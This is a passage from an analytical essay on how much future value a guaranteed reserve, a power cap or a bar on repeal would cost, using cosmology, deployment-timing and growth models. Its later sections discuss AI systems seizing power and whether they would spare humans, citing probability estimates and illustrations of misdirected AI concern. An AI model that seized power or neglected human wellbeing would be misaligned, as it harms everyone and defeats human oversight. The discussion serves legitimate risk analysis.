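Ord's calculations assume that dark energy stays constant, and recent surveys have cast some doubt on that. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In the standard model, w is always −1. If w stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If it stays above −1/3, there is no limit on how many galaxies can be reached.

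The doubts come mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies from Arizona. Its first three years of data suggest that expansion is still speeding up, but by less and less, Schilling (2026) explains in *Dark energy could be fading*. The strength of the evidence depends on what researchers combine with the DESI data. According to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026), the preference for changing dark energy was originally 3.1 sigma with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Adding data on exploding stars gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. If dark energy were constant, a three-sigma result would turn up by chance about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want five sigma before they announce a discovery.

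Results from 2026 are mixed on whether dark energy changes over time. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds no significant preference for changing dark energy in DESI data alone, but a 2.8 sigma preference when microwave background data are added. In July, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) added a new measurement based on light from distant quasars, which slightly reduced the disagreement between DESI and the microwave background. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines DESI with six years of data from the Dark Energy Survey and finds a 3.0 sigma preference for change. That preference ranges from 2.3 to 3.2 sigma when one measurement at a time is left out. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports that a new catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars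 also suggests change.

Experts haven't settled the matter. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is convinced by the DESI result, and the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou, who is confident the team has misinterpreted it. DESI finished its planned map in April 2026 and will keep observing into 2028, according to EarthSky's *DESI's 3D map of the universe is complete!* (2026).

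The relative loss from delay doesn't depend much on who is right. Whatever dark energy does later, light crosses one light year of the map this year, so a year's delay shortens our reach by one light year. If the total reach is R light years, the share of volume lost each year is about 3/R. Weaker dark energy makes R larger and the share smaller. If R were twice Ord's figure, there would be eight times as many reachable galaxies. We would lose about twelve a year instead of three, but the share lost would halve, to about one part in 11 billion.

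The combined fit from the Dark Energy Survey and DESI puts w at about −0.82 today and rising. If we extend the fit's formula into the future, w would pass −1/3 once space had stretched by another 77%, perhaps 10 billion years from now. If dark energy kept fading after that, no galaxy would be permanently out of reach. But cosmologists chose the formula to describe the past, so it is a poor basis for a forecast. Ord doubts that resources would be infinite even with no limit on distance, because most matter may decay before anyone arrives and other civilisations may get there first.

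Dark energy could also fade so far that expansion reverses and the universe collapses. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted one model of fading dark energy and found a 93.8% preference for a future change that could end this way. That percentage applies within their model and isn't the probability of a collapse. Schilling describes the possibility as remote. A collapse would set a deadline, so late starters would lose time as well as distance. Still, a year's delay would lose even a millionth of everything only if the end were within a few million years, and the surveys suggest a much more gradual weakening.

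### If other civilisations are expanding too

Everything so far assumes that nobody else wants the same galaxies. Bostrom avoided the problem by counting only the Virgo Supercluster. He noted that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that others won't have settled much of it before we arrive.

An apparently empty sky is weak evidence that we are alone, because we see distant galaxies as they were long ago. If a civilisation expanded towards us at nearly the speed of light, it would arrive almost as soon as we noticed it. Ord calculates that one expanding at half the speed of light would seem to approach at the full speed of light. A civilisation up to 33 billion light years away, twice as far as we could reach, could compete with us for some galaxies if it started expanding now.

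Competition increases the loss from delay. Suppose we are surrounded by rivals who expand as fast as we do. If we start a year later, the frontier where we meet them moves about half a light year towards us. With a frontier F light years away, we therefore lose about 1.5/F of our territory for each year of delay. If F is a tenth of Ord's 16.5 billion light years, we can reach about 20 million galaxies, and each year of delay loses roughly one part in a billion of them. That is five times the rate without rivals but still tiny. To lose a millionth a year, we would have to meet the rivals 1.5 million light years away, which is closer than the Andromeda galaxy.

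Galaxies that aliens reach first may still produce value. On the total view, alien wellbeing counts as much as ours, so by arriving second we lose only the difference between the value we would have created in a galaxy and the value they create there. Counting lost galaxies understates the loss if the aliens would do something terrible with them, and arriving late is a gain if they would do better than us.

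### The danger of waiting in one place

Even on a linear total view, the galaxies that recede out of reach may be the smallest loss from delay. A civilisation spread over many stars could survive a disaster that would wipe out one living around a single star. Suppose, purely for illustration, that staying put exposes humanity to an extra 0.1% chance of extinction each year. The expected loss from that risk over a year's delay would be five million times the loss of the three galaxies.

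*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares background dangers like these with the one-off danger of deploying superintelligent AI. Delay leaves more time to make the AI safe, but something else may destroy civilisation in the meantime. The best time to deploy is when another year of safety work would improve the odds by no more than the background danger worsens them. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept. Selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept even more risk.

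So a floor that takes ten years to negotiate may not be worth it if those years are dangerous, even though the galaxies lost to the delay wouldn't by themselves justify hurrying. If the negotiations calm an arms race, the delay may be worthwhile.

### People who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. On the person-affecting view, these deaths are the main loss from delay if advanced AI could have prevented them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on the total view, safety should always take priority over speed, but that someone who cares only about existing people also needs the good future to arrive before those people die of old age.

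Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this implies. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. Suppose superintelligent AI, if it goes well, cures ageing and keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If deploying it immediately carries a chance x of killing everyone, and the only alternative is never to deploy it, deployment raises average life expectancy when

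(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to about 33%.

Adding the option to wait makes the model's optimal policy more cautious. About 2.5% of people die each year in the model. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than the chance that a person dies during that year and misses a deployment that would have gone well. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best delays for different starting risks. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is zero when the risk starts at 5%, about eight months at 20%, and 9.4 years at 50%. Giving somewhat less weight to distant years lengthens the last two delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

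A more detailed version assumes that safety work goes fastest just after researchers have a system capable enough to worry about. In this version, the best policy is often to develop that system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Negotiators who want to use such a pause to agree on a floor should therefore have their draft ready when it begins.

For a floor that delays life-saving AI, the required benefit is far larger on this view. If the chance of a good future is 50%, a one-year delay has to raise it by about 1.3 percentage points to make up for the people who die waiting. Making up for the three lost galaxies takes about a hundred-millionth of a point. After thirty years at the model's death rate, only 47% of the people now alive would still be living, so even a floor that raised the chance of success from 50% to 100% wouldn't quite make up for the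 deaths.

Average life expectancy doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected fraction of people killed or the chance that everyone dies, so a plan certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years each would pass the simple test. His later models are somewhat more cautious because they give extra years less weight the longer someone already expects to live. But giving priority to the worst off usually favours speed, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

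Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the analysis leaves out most of what people care about. Many want there to be future generations, and Haggstrom suspects that most would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an issue Bostrom does not address. The demand for consent is a reason to spend some time on a floor, because people can't sensibly agree to a gamble until they know what they would get if it succeeded.

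In the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the paper leaves out factors needed to find the best date all things considered. One critic in the online discussion predicts that people will quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. A reply defends studying the person-affecting view on its own, as one component of a more complicated moral outlook. Used that way, the paper shows why someone with mixed moral views can't dismiss a ten-year delay just because it loses so few galaxies.

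Much of this conflict goes away if a floor delays spacecraft without delaying medicine. Rules about who may claim other galaxies can wait until just before the first long-distance launch. If people argued about them for a century, they would lose about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies, and doctors could use the new treatments in the meantime. The cap is harder to postpone, because someone might seize power as soon as superintelligent AI exists. If deployment has to wait for agreement on the cap, each year of argument could lead to about 60 million deaths.

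## Which limits on growth and power keep costing more over cosmic time?

A rule that slightly slows growth can seem much more dangerous than a one-off delay, because growth compounds. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 1.9%. The faster one is 2.7 times as large after a thousand years, and about 20,000 times as large after ten thousand. If growth continued like that, a floor that lowered it by a tenth of a percentage point would eventually foreclose almost all future value.

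But growth can't go on like that with a finite amount of matter and energy, and once the faster economy stops growing, the slower one catches up. The limits that foreclose the most value over cosmic time are those that still apply after growth has ended, such as a lower top speed for spacecraft.

### The future as the area under a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord graphs the value humanity produces each year, v, against time. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, which equals the future's length in years, τ, times the average annual value, v̄. Later years count as much as earlier ones.

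Ord describes four simple ways to improve the curve. An advancement moves the whole curve earlier. A speed-up compresses it, so every stage takes less time. A gain raises it by a fixed amount, and an enhancement raises it by a fixed percentage. A floor reduces future value through the same changes in reverse, which Ord calls delays, slow-downs, losses and diminutions. In the table, v₀ is the height of the curve today and v₁ is its height at the end.

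| Change | How a floor might cause it | Value lost if the end date is fixed | Does the cost grow with the length of the future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of D years | Negotiations hold everything up | (v₁ − v₀) × D | No |
| Slow-down: every stage takes a fraction s longer | Inspections hamper every project | (v₁ − v̄) × s × τ | Yes, unless the curve levels off |
| Loss of c a year | The reserve takes a fixed amount | c × τ | Yes |
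| Diminution by a fraction f | The reserve takes a fixed percentage | f × v̄ × τ | Yes |

The first two formulas are approximations for small changes. A delay of D years adds D years at about today's level and removes D years at the final level from the end. The value lost therefore depends on how good the final years are, but not on the total number of years.

For example, suppose humanity will soon produce 1,000 times as much value a year as it does now, and will keep that up for a million years. A 100-year delay would then lose about as much value as a permanent 0.01% reduction. If the future lasts a billion years instead, the delay loses no more than before, but the reduction loses a thousand times as much.

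The value lost to a slow-down depends on the gap between the curve's final height and its average height. If the curve climbs for a few thousand years and then stays level for billions, that gap is tiny, because nearly all the years are at the final height. The slow-down lengthens only the climb, so it amounts to a delay.

Ord warns that many apparent enhancements aren't permanent, because somebody would have made the same improvement later anyway. Likewise, a bad rule that people would repeal after a century lowers the curve only for that century, but a bar on repeal can make the reduction permanent.

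All the losses in the table assume that something outside our control fixes the end date, such as a star burning out. But the end may instead come from our own progress, for example if we invent a technology that destroys us. In that case, a delay also postpones the end, adding D years at today's level, so it makes the future slightly better (provided life today is worth having). A slow-down makes the future much better, because every stage lasts longer. Ord notes that accounting for risk could change this, since a year spent waiting may carry its own dangers.

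Because space is expanding, each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies permanently out of reach, which lowers the final height of the curve by the same fraction. So even a delay causes a small diminution, and the loss from that diminution grows with the length of the future.

Ord treats a better chance of survival as equivalent to an enhancement, so the break-even rule given earlier applies directly to a permanent diminution. Improving the chance of survival by only about one part in a million would make up for a one-year delay in a million-year future.

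These calculations require that value adds up across time. The value of any one year can level off as its population grows, but the calculations fail if extra people matter less the more people have ever lived.

### What slower growth loses

The number of years it takes to get from one level of power, P₀, to a higher one, P, at a steady growth rate g is

t = ln(P/P₀) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, use this formula to project humanity's energy use. They find that it has grown by about 2.6% a year since 1850, and by about 2% a year since 1975. At 2.6%, humanity would be using the equivalent of the Sun's full output by about the year 3140.

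Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts today. At 2% annual growth, its power use would reach the Sun's output of 4 × 10^26 watts in about 1,530 years. At 1.9%, it would take about 1,610 years. When the faster civilisation reaches that level, the slower one has only about a fifth of its power, but it reaches the same level about 80 years later. If each sets out for other galaxies at that point, the delay loses the slower one about 1.6 × 10^-8 of the endowment.

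| Growth without the rule | Growth with the rule | Delay in reaching the Sun's output | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% | 80 years | 1.6 × 10^-8 |
| 2% | 1% | 1,530 years | 3 × 10^-7 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 29,000 years | 6 × 10^-6 |
| 30% | 15% | 100 years | 2 × 10^-8 |
| 2% | 0% | for ever | nearly everything |

Cutting growth to a twentieth of its normal rate loses six millionths of the galaxies, but stopping it loses nearly all of them. The fourth row uses a 30% growth rate because many people expect AI to make growth much faster. Halving that rate adds a delay of only about a century, because growing until we capture all the Sun's light takes so little time at 30%. The losses are smaller still if the first long-distance spacecraft leave before then. If they leave once humanity uses as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth, growing at 1.9% instead of 2% delays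 them by only about 24 years.

The level at which growth stops therefore matters far more than its speed. A floor that kept industry on Earth for ever would stop growth quite soon, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that using 2.2 × 10^16 watts from sources other than sunlight would warm the planet by about 12°C, which they take as roughly the most that people could survive. Energy use growing at 2% a year would reach that limit by about 2370 and then have to level off, at less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's output.

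### If growth had no ceiling

If annual value had no ceiling, the loss from even a short delay would keep growing. If annual value rose by 2% a year until the end, a one-year delay would make every later year 2% worse, so it would act like a diminution. An 80-year delay would lose about 80% of all future value, and permanently slower growth would lose nearly all of it. In a summary of his chapter for Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), Ord explains that he considers such sustained growth unlikely over the very long run.

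Growth of 2% a year for ten thousand years would multiply the value produced each year by about 10^86. Ord puts the total energy of the affectable universe, including the energy locked up in matter, at about 10^70 joules. Each joule would have to produce about 10^16 times as much value a year as all of humanity does now. People may keep finding better uses for energy, but surely not enough to sustain that growth.

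Even if dark energy faded and no galaxy were permanently out of reach, the speed of light would still keep growth from compounding forever. A settled region whose volume grows by 2% a year has to expand at the speed of light by the time its radius reaches 150 light years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra call this the "light cage limit". After that point, volume can grow no faster than the cube of time.

Under cubic growth, a late start matters less over time. Suppose two civilisations expand at the speed of light and one starts 80 years after the other. When the first has been expanding for a thousand years, the second has settled 22% less space. After a million years, the gap is about 0.02%. In the standard model of cosmology, the gap keeps shrinking until the expansion of space fixes it at a fraction of around 1.6 × 10^-8.

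### Lower speeds and shorter distances

A civilisation with a lower top speed, by contrast, never catches up. The volume it can reach grows with the cube of its top speed, so a permanent 10% cut in speed loses 27% of the reachable galaxies. Even a 1% cut loses 3%, as much as a delay of about 150 million years, and halving the speed loses 87.5%.

A floor could unintentionally lower spacecraft speeds. The nightwatchman's AI enforcer, for example, would add weight to every spacecraft. At speeds well below that of light, a spacecraft that is 10% heavier but launches with the same energy travels nearly 5% slower and reaches 13% less volume. The launcher could avoid this by using 10% more energy. But if the floor also limited the energy of each launch, perhaps because very fast spacecraft could serve as weapons, the loss would be permanent.

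Braking raises a similar problem. A fast spacecraft needs a lot of fuel to stop, and carrying that fuel makes it much harder to launch. According to Ord, a spacecraft could instead let the expansion of space slow it down, but this could cut its range by as much as half. A safety rule that banned powerful engines might force settlers to stop this way, putting up to seven-eighths of the galaxies they could otherwise have reached beyond their range. At very low speeds, the cube law no longer applies and the loss is greater. Below about 0.2% of the speed of light, spacecraft from Earth might never leave the Milky Way.

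A rule can also directly limit how far humanity expands. A permanent ban on leaving the Local Group would leave humanity with 55 of about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, that forecloses nearly everything. It might foreclose very little on a bounded view that limits the value humanity itself can add, since 55 galaxies could hold far more people than the common-sense utopia described earlier. If the ban lasted only a century, it would be an ordinary delay and lose about one part in 50 million, so making it permanent multiplies the loss by about 50 million on the linear view.

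Some rules would limit how far people could settle without mentioning distance. If every settlement had to report to Earth after it was founded, people could settle only the 2 billion or so galaxies near enough for a round trip, a tenth of the total.

Requiring Earth's permission for each new step would be far worse. Suppose settlers travel at almost the speed of light and advance a million light years at a time, but before each advance they send a request to Earth and wait for the answer, which takes longer the farther out they are. After n advances, the journeys and waits have used up about n² million light years of light's remaining range. That range is about 16,500 million light years, so they can make only about 128 advances. They would reach roughly 10,000 galaxies, less than a millionth of what they could have reached without the waits. An enforcer that travels with the settlers and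 decides on the spot avoids the wait, which is a strong argument for the nightwatchman's design.

### How a cap on power slows growth

A cap on each actor's share of power needn't limit the total. If nobody may hold more than 10%, ten or more actors can still use everything there is, though the cap may make them slower to do so.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers an arrangement in which rival powers agree to grow in proportion to one another, and each retaliates if another grows too fast. This works only if they can observe one another's resources and capabilities, and if no single breach is enough to win outright. Because the rule holds the faster rival to the slower one's pace, two equal rivals that could grow by 3% and 2% a year would reach the Sun's output about 500 years later than the faster one could have. That delay would lose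 them about a ten-millionth of the reachable galaxies.

Inspections would also take time and staff, and rivals who don't trust one another would each build their own laboratories, factories and defences. Forethought suggests that rivals could merge some duplicated functions, as European countries did with trade policy and competition regulation. This would save resources, and everyone would lose more from a conflict. It would also concentrate those functions, so the members would have to stop anyone from taking control of them.

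While growth continues, inspections and duplication only slow it down, so little value is lost in the long run. But if they continue after growth has ended, they permanently reduce the value produced. Inspections that permanently used 1% of all resources would lose as much value as a delay of 50 million years. If they needed only a fixed amount of resources, the loss would be negligible by the time growth ended.

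### What limits on size have cost so far

No government has tried a permanent cap on power, but many have limited the size of businesses or made it expensive to grow. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below this threshold. Firms just below it also responded less when demand for their exports rose, apparently because they didn't want to reach 50 employees.

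Aghion and colleagues fit a model of the economy to these data and estimate that the French rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits. The rules cut innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6% and reduces welfare by the equivalent of at least 2.2% of consumption. Over cosmic time, the same drop in growth would delay humanity's use of the Sun's full energy output by about 110 years and lose about 2 × 10^-8 of the reachable galaxies. As a share, the welfare loss is around a million times larger than the loss of galaxies, largely because the economic model gives less weight to later years and lets growth continue forever. Slower growth can therefore seriously harm the next few generations while having almost no effect over billions of years.

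The French rules discouraged small improvements but not radical ones. The study identified radical improvements by their later citations and the novelty of the patents' wording. If long-run growth depends mainly on breakthroughs, a cap might slow it less than the French figures suggest. But a cap could also slow it more, because it forbids exceeding a certain size, while the French rules only make being larger more expensive.

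India came closer to a real cap when, for decades, it reserved many products for small manufacturers, who had to stop making them if their investment grew beyond a fixed limit. Martin, Nataraj and Harrison (2017), in *In with the Big, Out with the Small*, studied 2000 to 2007, when the government lifted most of these restrictions. In a district with average exposure to the change, employment rose by about 6%. New entrants and firms that the limit had held back accounted for the growth, while smaller existing producers shrank. Martin and colleagues also cite a simulation in which ending the policy raises manufacturing output per worker by nearly 7%.

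A loss of that kind shrinks the economy but doesn't necessarily slow its growth. At 2% growth, an economy makes up for a 7% shortfall in less than four years, so while growth continued, the restriction would amount to a very short delay. If it had the same effect after growth ended, it would permanently lower output by about 6.5%.

Fisheries are a better guide to what happens at a ceiling, because regulators limit the total catch. In Alaska's halibut and sablefish fisheries, boat owners can trade shares of the catch, but the rules reserve part of it for smaller vessels and limit corporate ownership and consolidation, according to California Sea Grant, a marine research programme. People had feared that larger operators would buy out smaller ones, according to *The Costs of Competing Goals in Fishery Management* in the magazine *Resources*. Aspelund (2025) notes that similar limits are common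 in markets for water and pollution permits.

Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew (2015), in *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs*, estimate that the trading restrictions reduce resource rent, the value of the catch minus all the costs of fishing, by 25% for halibut and 9% for sablefish. The loss recurs for as long as the restrictions last, and the fisheries can't make up for it by growing. But these percentages overstate the total loss, because rent doesn't include the value of keeping more boats at work and fishing communities intact.

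These are small industries run by people, so the percentages may not carry over to an economy run largely by AI. The loss from a cap could be far more than 25% if big projects had much larger advantages in such an economy, but it might be almost nothing if independent AI systems could cooperate as smoothly as the parts of one organisation.

### When a cap becomes a ceiling

A cap on shares can also stop growth completely. If nobody may hold more than 10% of all power, the total can keep growing only while at least ten actors keep growing. Suppose there are exactly ten, each with 10%, and one decides it has enough. The other nine must then stop too, because any further growth would take at least one of them over the limit. A single country that preferred to live quietly on Earth could limit all of civilisation to ten times that country's size. It could also demand large concessions in return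 for agreeing to grow.

The cap would need to let new actors form, or let a large actor split into independent parts. Splitting only works if somebody can check that the parts are independent, which would be difficult if copies of the same AI system ran them all. Another approach is to limit how much people can give away rather than how much they can hold. Forethought suggests, for example, that nobody should be able to stake more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. This would slow the concentration of wealth through bad deals without limiting anyone's growth to that of their neighbours, but it wouldn't stop an actor from gaining power by other means.

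Capping power at an absolute amount would be riskier. If nobody could control more power than the Sun's output, eight billion people could together use less than a ten-billionth of the starlight in the affectable universe. The limit would seem extremely generous for the first thousand years or so, but once it began to constrain people, a bar on repeal would prevent anyone from raising it.

A cap also needn't apply across the whole universe forever. According to Ord, in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have cut each group of galaxies off from the others. Nobody in one group could then threaten anyone in another, or check whether they were obeying the cap. Each group might still need its own cap, but limiting the groups' combined power would no longer protect anybody.

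## Would good futures meet the floor without being forced to?

These limits would foreclose nothing in a future where people stayed within them anyway, and there are reasons to expect that people in good futures would. A rich civilisation could give everyone now alive a good life with far less than a billionth of its resources, and a world in which those people live well is better according to almost every moral outlook. If good futures would meet the floor anyway, it would constrain only bad ones, and the value it foreclosed would be close to zero, even before counting its benefits.

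This argument is strong for the reserve, weaker for the cap, and weakest for the bar on repeal.

### Two good futures, clause by clause

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a common-sense utopia whose hundred billion inhabitants can live on Earth or beyond it, do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and choose from many communities and cultures. Science keeps advancing without endangering anyone, and Earth is a natural paradise.

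The reserve wouldn't bind in that utopia. A megawatt for each of a hundred billion people is only 2.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, so people now alive would already have everything the reserve guarantees. The sample clause could still technically bind, because it locks up a fixed stock of resources, while the utopia might provide for everyone out of ordinary income. A clause that guaranteed the result rather than the stock would avoid this problem.

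It's unclear whether the cap would constrain this utopia, because the description leaves out who holds power. A thousand equal states could keep the peace, but so could a world government or a single AI guardian, both of which the cap would forbid. The bar on repeal has no effect while everyone is happy with the other clauses. But people in this utopia keep learning, so a later generation might find a good reason to weaken those clauses, and the bar would then do harm.

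If a future is optimised for a linear view, and the best use of matter turns out to be running enormous numbers of blissful digital minds, the reserve does constrain it, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce bliss. But the reserve would foreclose almost none of the value, even if sparing people delayed expansion by a month. The cap would foreclose nothing if many independent groups came to share the linear view, since they could fill the universe with bliss without breaking the cap. If this future could come about only through one group taking control, the cap would rule it out, and nearly all of its value would be lost.

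| Clause | Common-sense utopia | Future optimised for a linear view |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Already met | Binds, at almost no cost |
| Cap | Binds if one institution keeps the peace | Binds if one actor is in charge, and might then cost nearly everything |
| Bar on repeal | Binds once people want to weaken a clause | Binds once people want to weaken a clause |

Barring repeal of a clause forecloses as much future value as the clause itself does. Making the reserve permanent forecloses very little in either future, but making a badly designed cap permanent could foreclose a great deal.

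### What people with different aims could agree on

People who want a good life near home hardly compete with people who want to fill the universe. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society where most people hold common-sense views and a small group are total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible. The groups make a deal: the majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the minority gets every other galaxy within reach. Both groups get nearly everything they want. If the minority started with 1% of the galaxies, the deal would make the future almost a hundred times better by its own standards, and the majority would give up only galaxies it had little use for.

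Similar deals are possible when some people want resources soon and others can wait, or when some accept risks that others would give up resources to avoid. The same resources can also serve two aims at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create minds that have both. Forethought expects superintelligent negotiators to find many more of these deals than people can, and it expects unbreakable contracts to remove the need for trust. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill now thinks that the future, if humanity survives, will on average be 5% to 10% as good as it could be, up from his earlier estimate of under 1%.

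The deal over the Milky Way works because only one side cares much about the distant galaxies. Two groups with different linear views would both want them. Even if they could use every galaxy in a way that suited both almost perfectly, each would get only about twice the value of an even split, according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). So trade may not produce a mostly-great future if few people aim at what is really best. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand has that aim, such people would make up about 1% of those with roughly linear preferences, and the other 99% would have different plans for the galaxies. All of these people could agree on the reserve much more easily, because leaving Earth alone would barely affect their plans.

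Threats could do more damage. Somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover handed over resources. If bad things matter more than good things, using even a small fraction of all resources to carry out such threats could cancel most of the value of the future. None of the three sample clauses would prevent this, but the nightwatchman's ban on astronomical suffering would. That ban would constrain hardly anyone except blackmailers.

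Trade also works badly when very few people hold power, because most moral views have nobody to bargain for them. Majority rule has a related flaw, since it lets most people ban something that matters enormously to a minority and hardly at all to anyone else. A cap on power could therefore make good deals more likely, as long as it left minorities free to pursue their own aims.

But people can trade only if they have something to offer. In the example, the majority could bargain for the Milky Way because it began with a claim on the other galaxies. People who begin with nothing would need somebody to give them a place to live.

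### The billionaire and the $77

Yudkowsky argues that we shouldn't expect such a gift just because the giver would lose very little by making it. His example in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) is Bernard Arnault, the head of a luxury-goods company, who then had about $170 billion. $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share is of the Sun's light, yet Arnault won't send a stranger $77. If he spent $77 on an expensive cookie, his wanting the cookie would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would.

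Having something to sell might not help either. Arnault would pay a stranger $77 for a cookie only if he couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this result assumes that both countries continue to exist. When cars replaced horses, many horses' work became worth less than their hay, and their owners sent them to glue factories. An AI might likewise get more from using Earth's sunlight itself than from anything people could make with it. People whose work is worth less than the resources they live on can't rely on trade to provide a reserve, though a reserve would give them something to trade with.

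Yudkowsky means the comparison narrowly, as an answer to people who think the solar system is so large that an AI would leave Earth alone whatever it wanted. Many critics accept this but reply that an AI probably would want people to survive, at least slightly. People spend much more than a millionth of their resources on creatures too weak to repay them. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers train them to treat people well, so they might come to care at least that much. Other critics object that Arnault refuses strangers partly because there are so many of them. Sending $77 to everyone alive would cost more than $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare. Earth's inhabitants would also be asking to keep something they already had.

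*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts rough numbers on this reply. It estimates about an 85% chance that AI systems that seized power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. They might care slightly themselves, or somebody else who cared, such as aliens they met later, might reward them for it. It puts the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%, because the AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, or might neglect such a minor goal, as human organisations usually do. The overall chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70%. A commenter on the post who finds the reasoning sensible still puts the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%.

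Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI's concern for humans has to be of exactly the right kind. An AI that cared slightly about "free people getting what they want" might govern forever by the moral standards of the 2020s. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals, or grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. They present these as illustrations, not predictions. A government or company could also keep the literal terms of a promise in a way that made it worthless.

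Most of this dispute is about bad futures, in which nobody who cares about people is in charge. If the people or AI systems in charge do want humans to live well, everyone agrees that providing for them would take only a small share of resources. But a future can be excellent on a linear view even if nobody in it cares about the people alive today. Yudkowsky's argument applies fully to such a future. Its inhabitants might refuse to provide the reserve, even though they would hardly notice the loss.

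### Why nobody pays to end extreme poverty

People care about one another, but they don't always provide guarantees, even cheap ones. *End of extreme poverty* (Kharas, Faye and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nearly ending extreme poverty would cost about 0.3% of world output a year, or 14% of what the world's billionaires gained in 2025. About 800 million people still live in extreme poverty.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries, home to half the world's poorest people. It estimates that cash payments of $170 billion a year would cut the share of people in extreme poverty in those countries from 12% to 1%. Worldwide, the payments would cost roughly $318 billion a year, according to Stanford's business school. Governments don't know exactly how poor each household is and have to guess from signs such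 as what its house is made of, which makes the payments about 5.5 times as expensive as they would be with perfect information. A universal payment would avoid the guessing but cost about five times as much as these targeted payments.

Rich countries aren't paying this bill. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that aid of all kinds fell by 23% in 2025, the largest drop on record, to $174 billion. That was 0.26% of the donors' national income, and only four countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%. If every donor had met the target, the extra money would have been about $295 billion, nearly enough to cover the whole cost. Donors have become richer since 2003, but they give almost the same share of their income as they did then, which was 0.25% according to Sahoo and colleagues.

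One reason is that each donor would rather somebody else paid. Christiano illustrates the problem in *Moral public goods* (2020) with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A noble loses 100 units of satisfaction by giving away a gold coin, and every noble gains one unit from knowing that the peasants have it. A noble who gives alone therefore loses a net 99 units. If all thousand give a coin, each loses 100 units and gains 1,000. So every noble would vote for a tax that made them all give, even though none would give voluntarily.

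Something similar could happen in a much richer world. Forethought models ten billion people who share $100 trillion equally. They care most about their own basic needs, then about private projects such as running simulations of themselves, and very slightly about a good that everyone values, such as new civilisations of happy people. Acting separately, they spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on private projects and nothing on the shared good. If they can make a binding agreement, they spend $99 trillion on the shared good, and everyone prefers the result. Unbreakable contracts might not be enough to produce this agreement, because each person would do best by staying out and letting the others sign. Governments have usually solved this problem with compulsory taxes.

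A compulsory reserve could work in the same way. Even in a future full of decent people, it could be a binding constraint, because people wouldn't fund it otherwise. Its gross cost could still be zero, since nearly everyone would be worse off, by their own standards, without it.

Free-riding can't be the whole explanation, because donors also have other priorities. In 2025 they gave more to Ukraine, counting money from European Union institutions, than directly to all of sub-Saharan Africa. There are also practical doubts about cash programmes. Small ones have worked well, but Kharas and colleagues say nobody has yet shown how extending them to an entire country would affect exchange rates or local politics.

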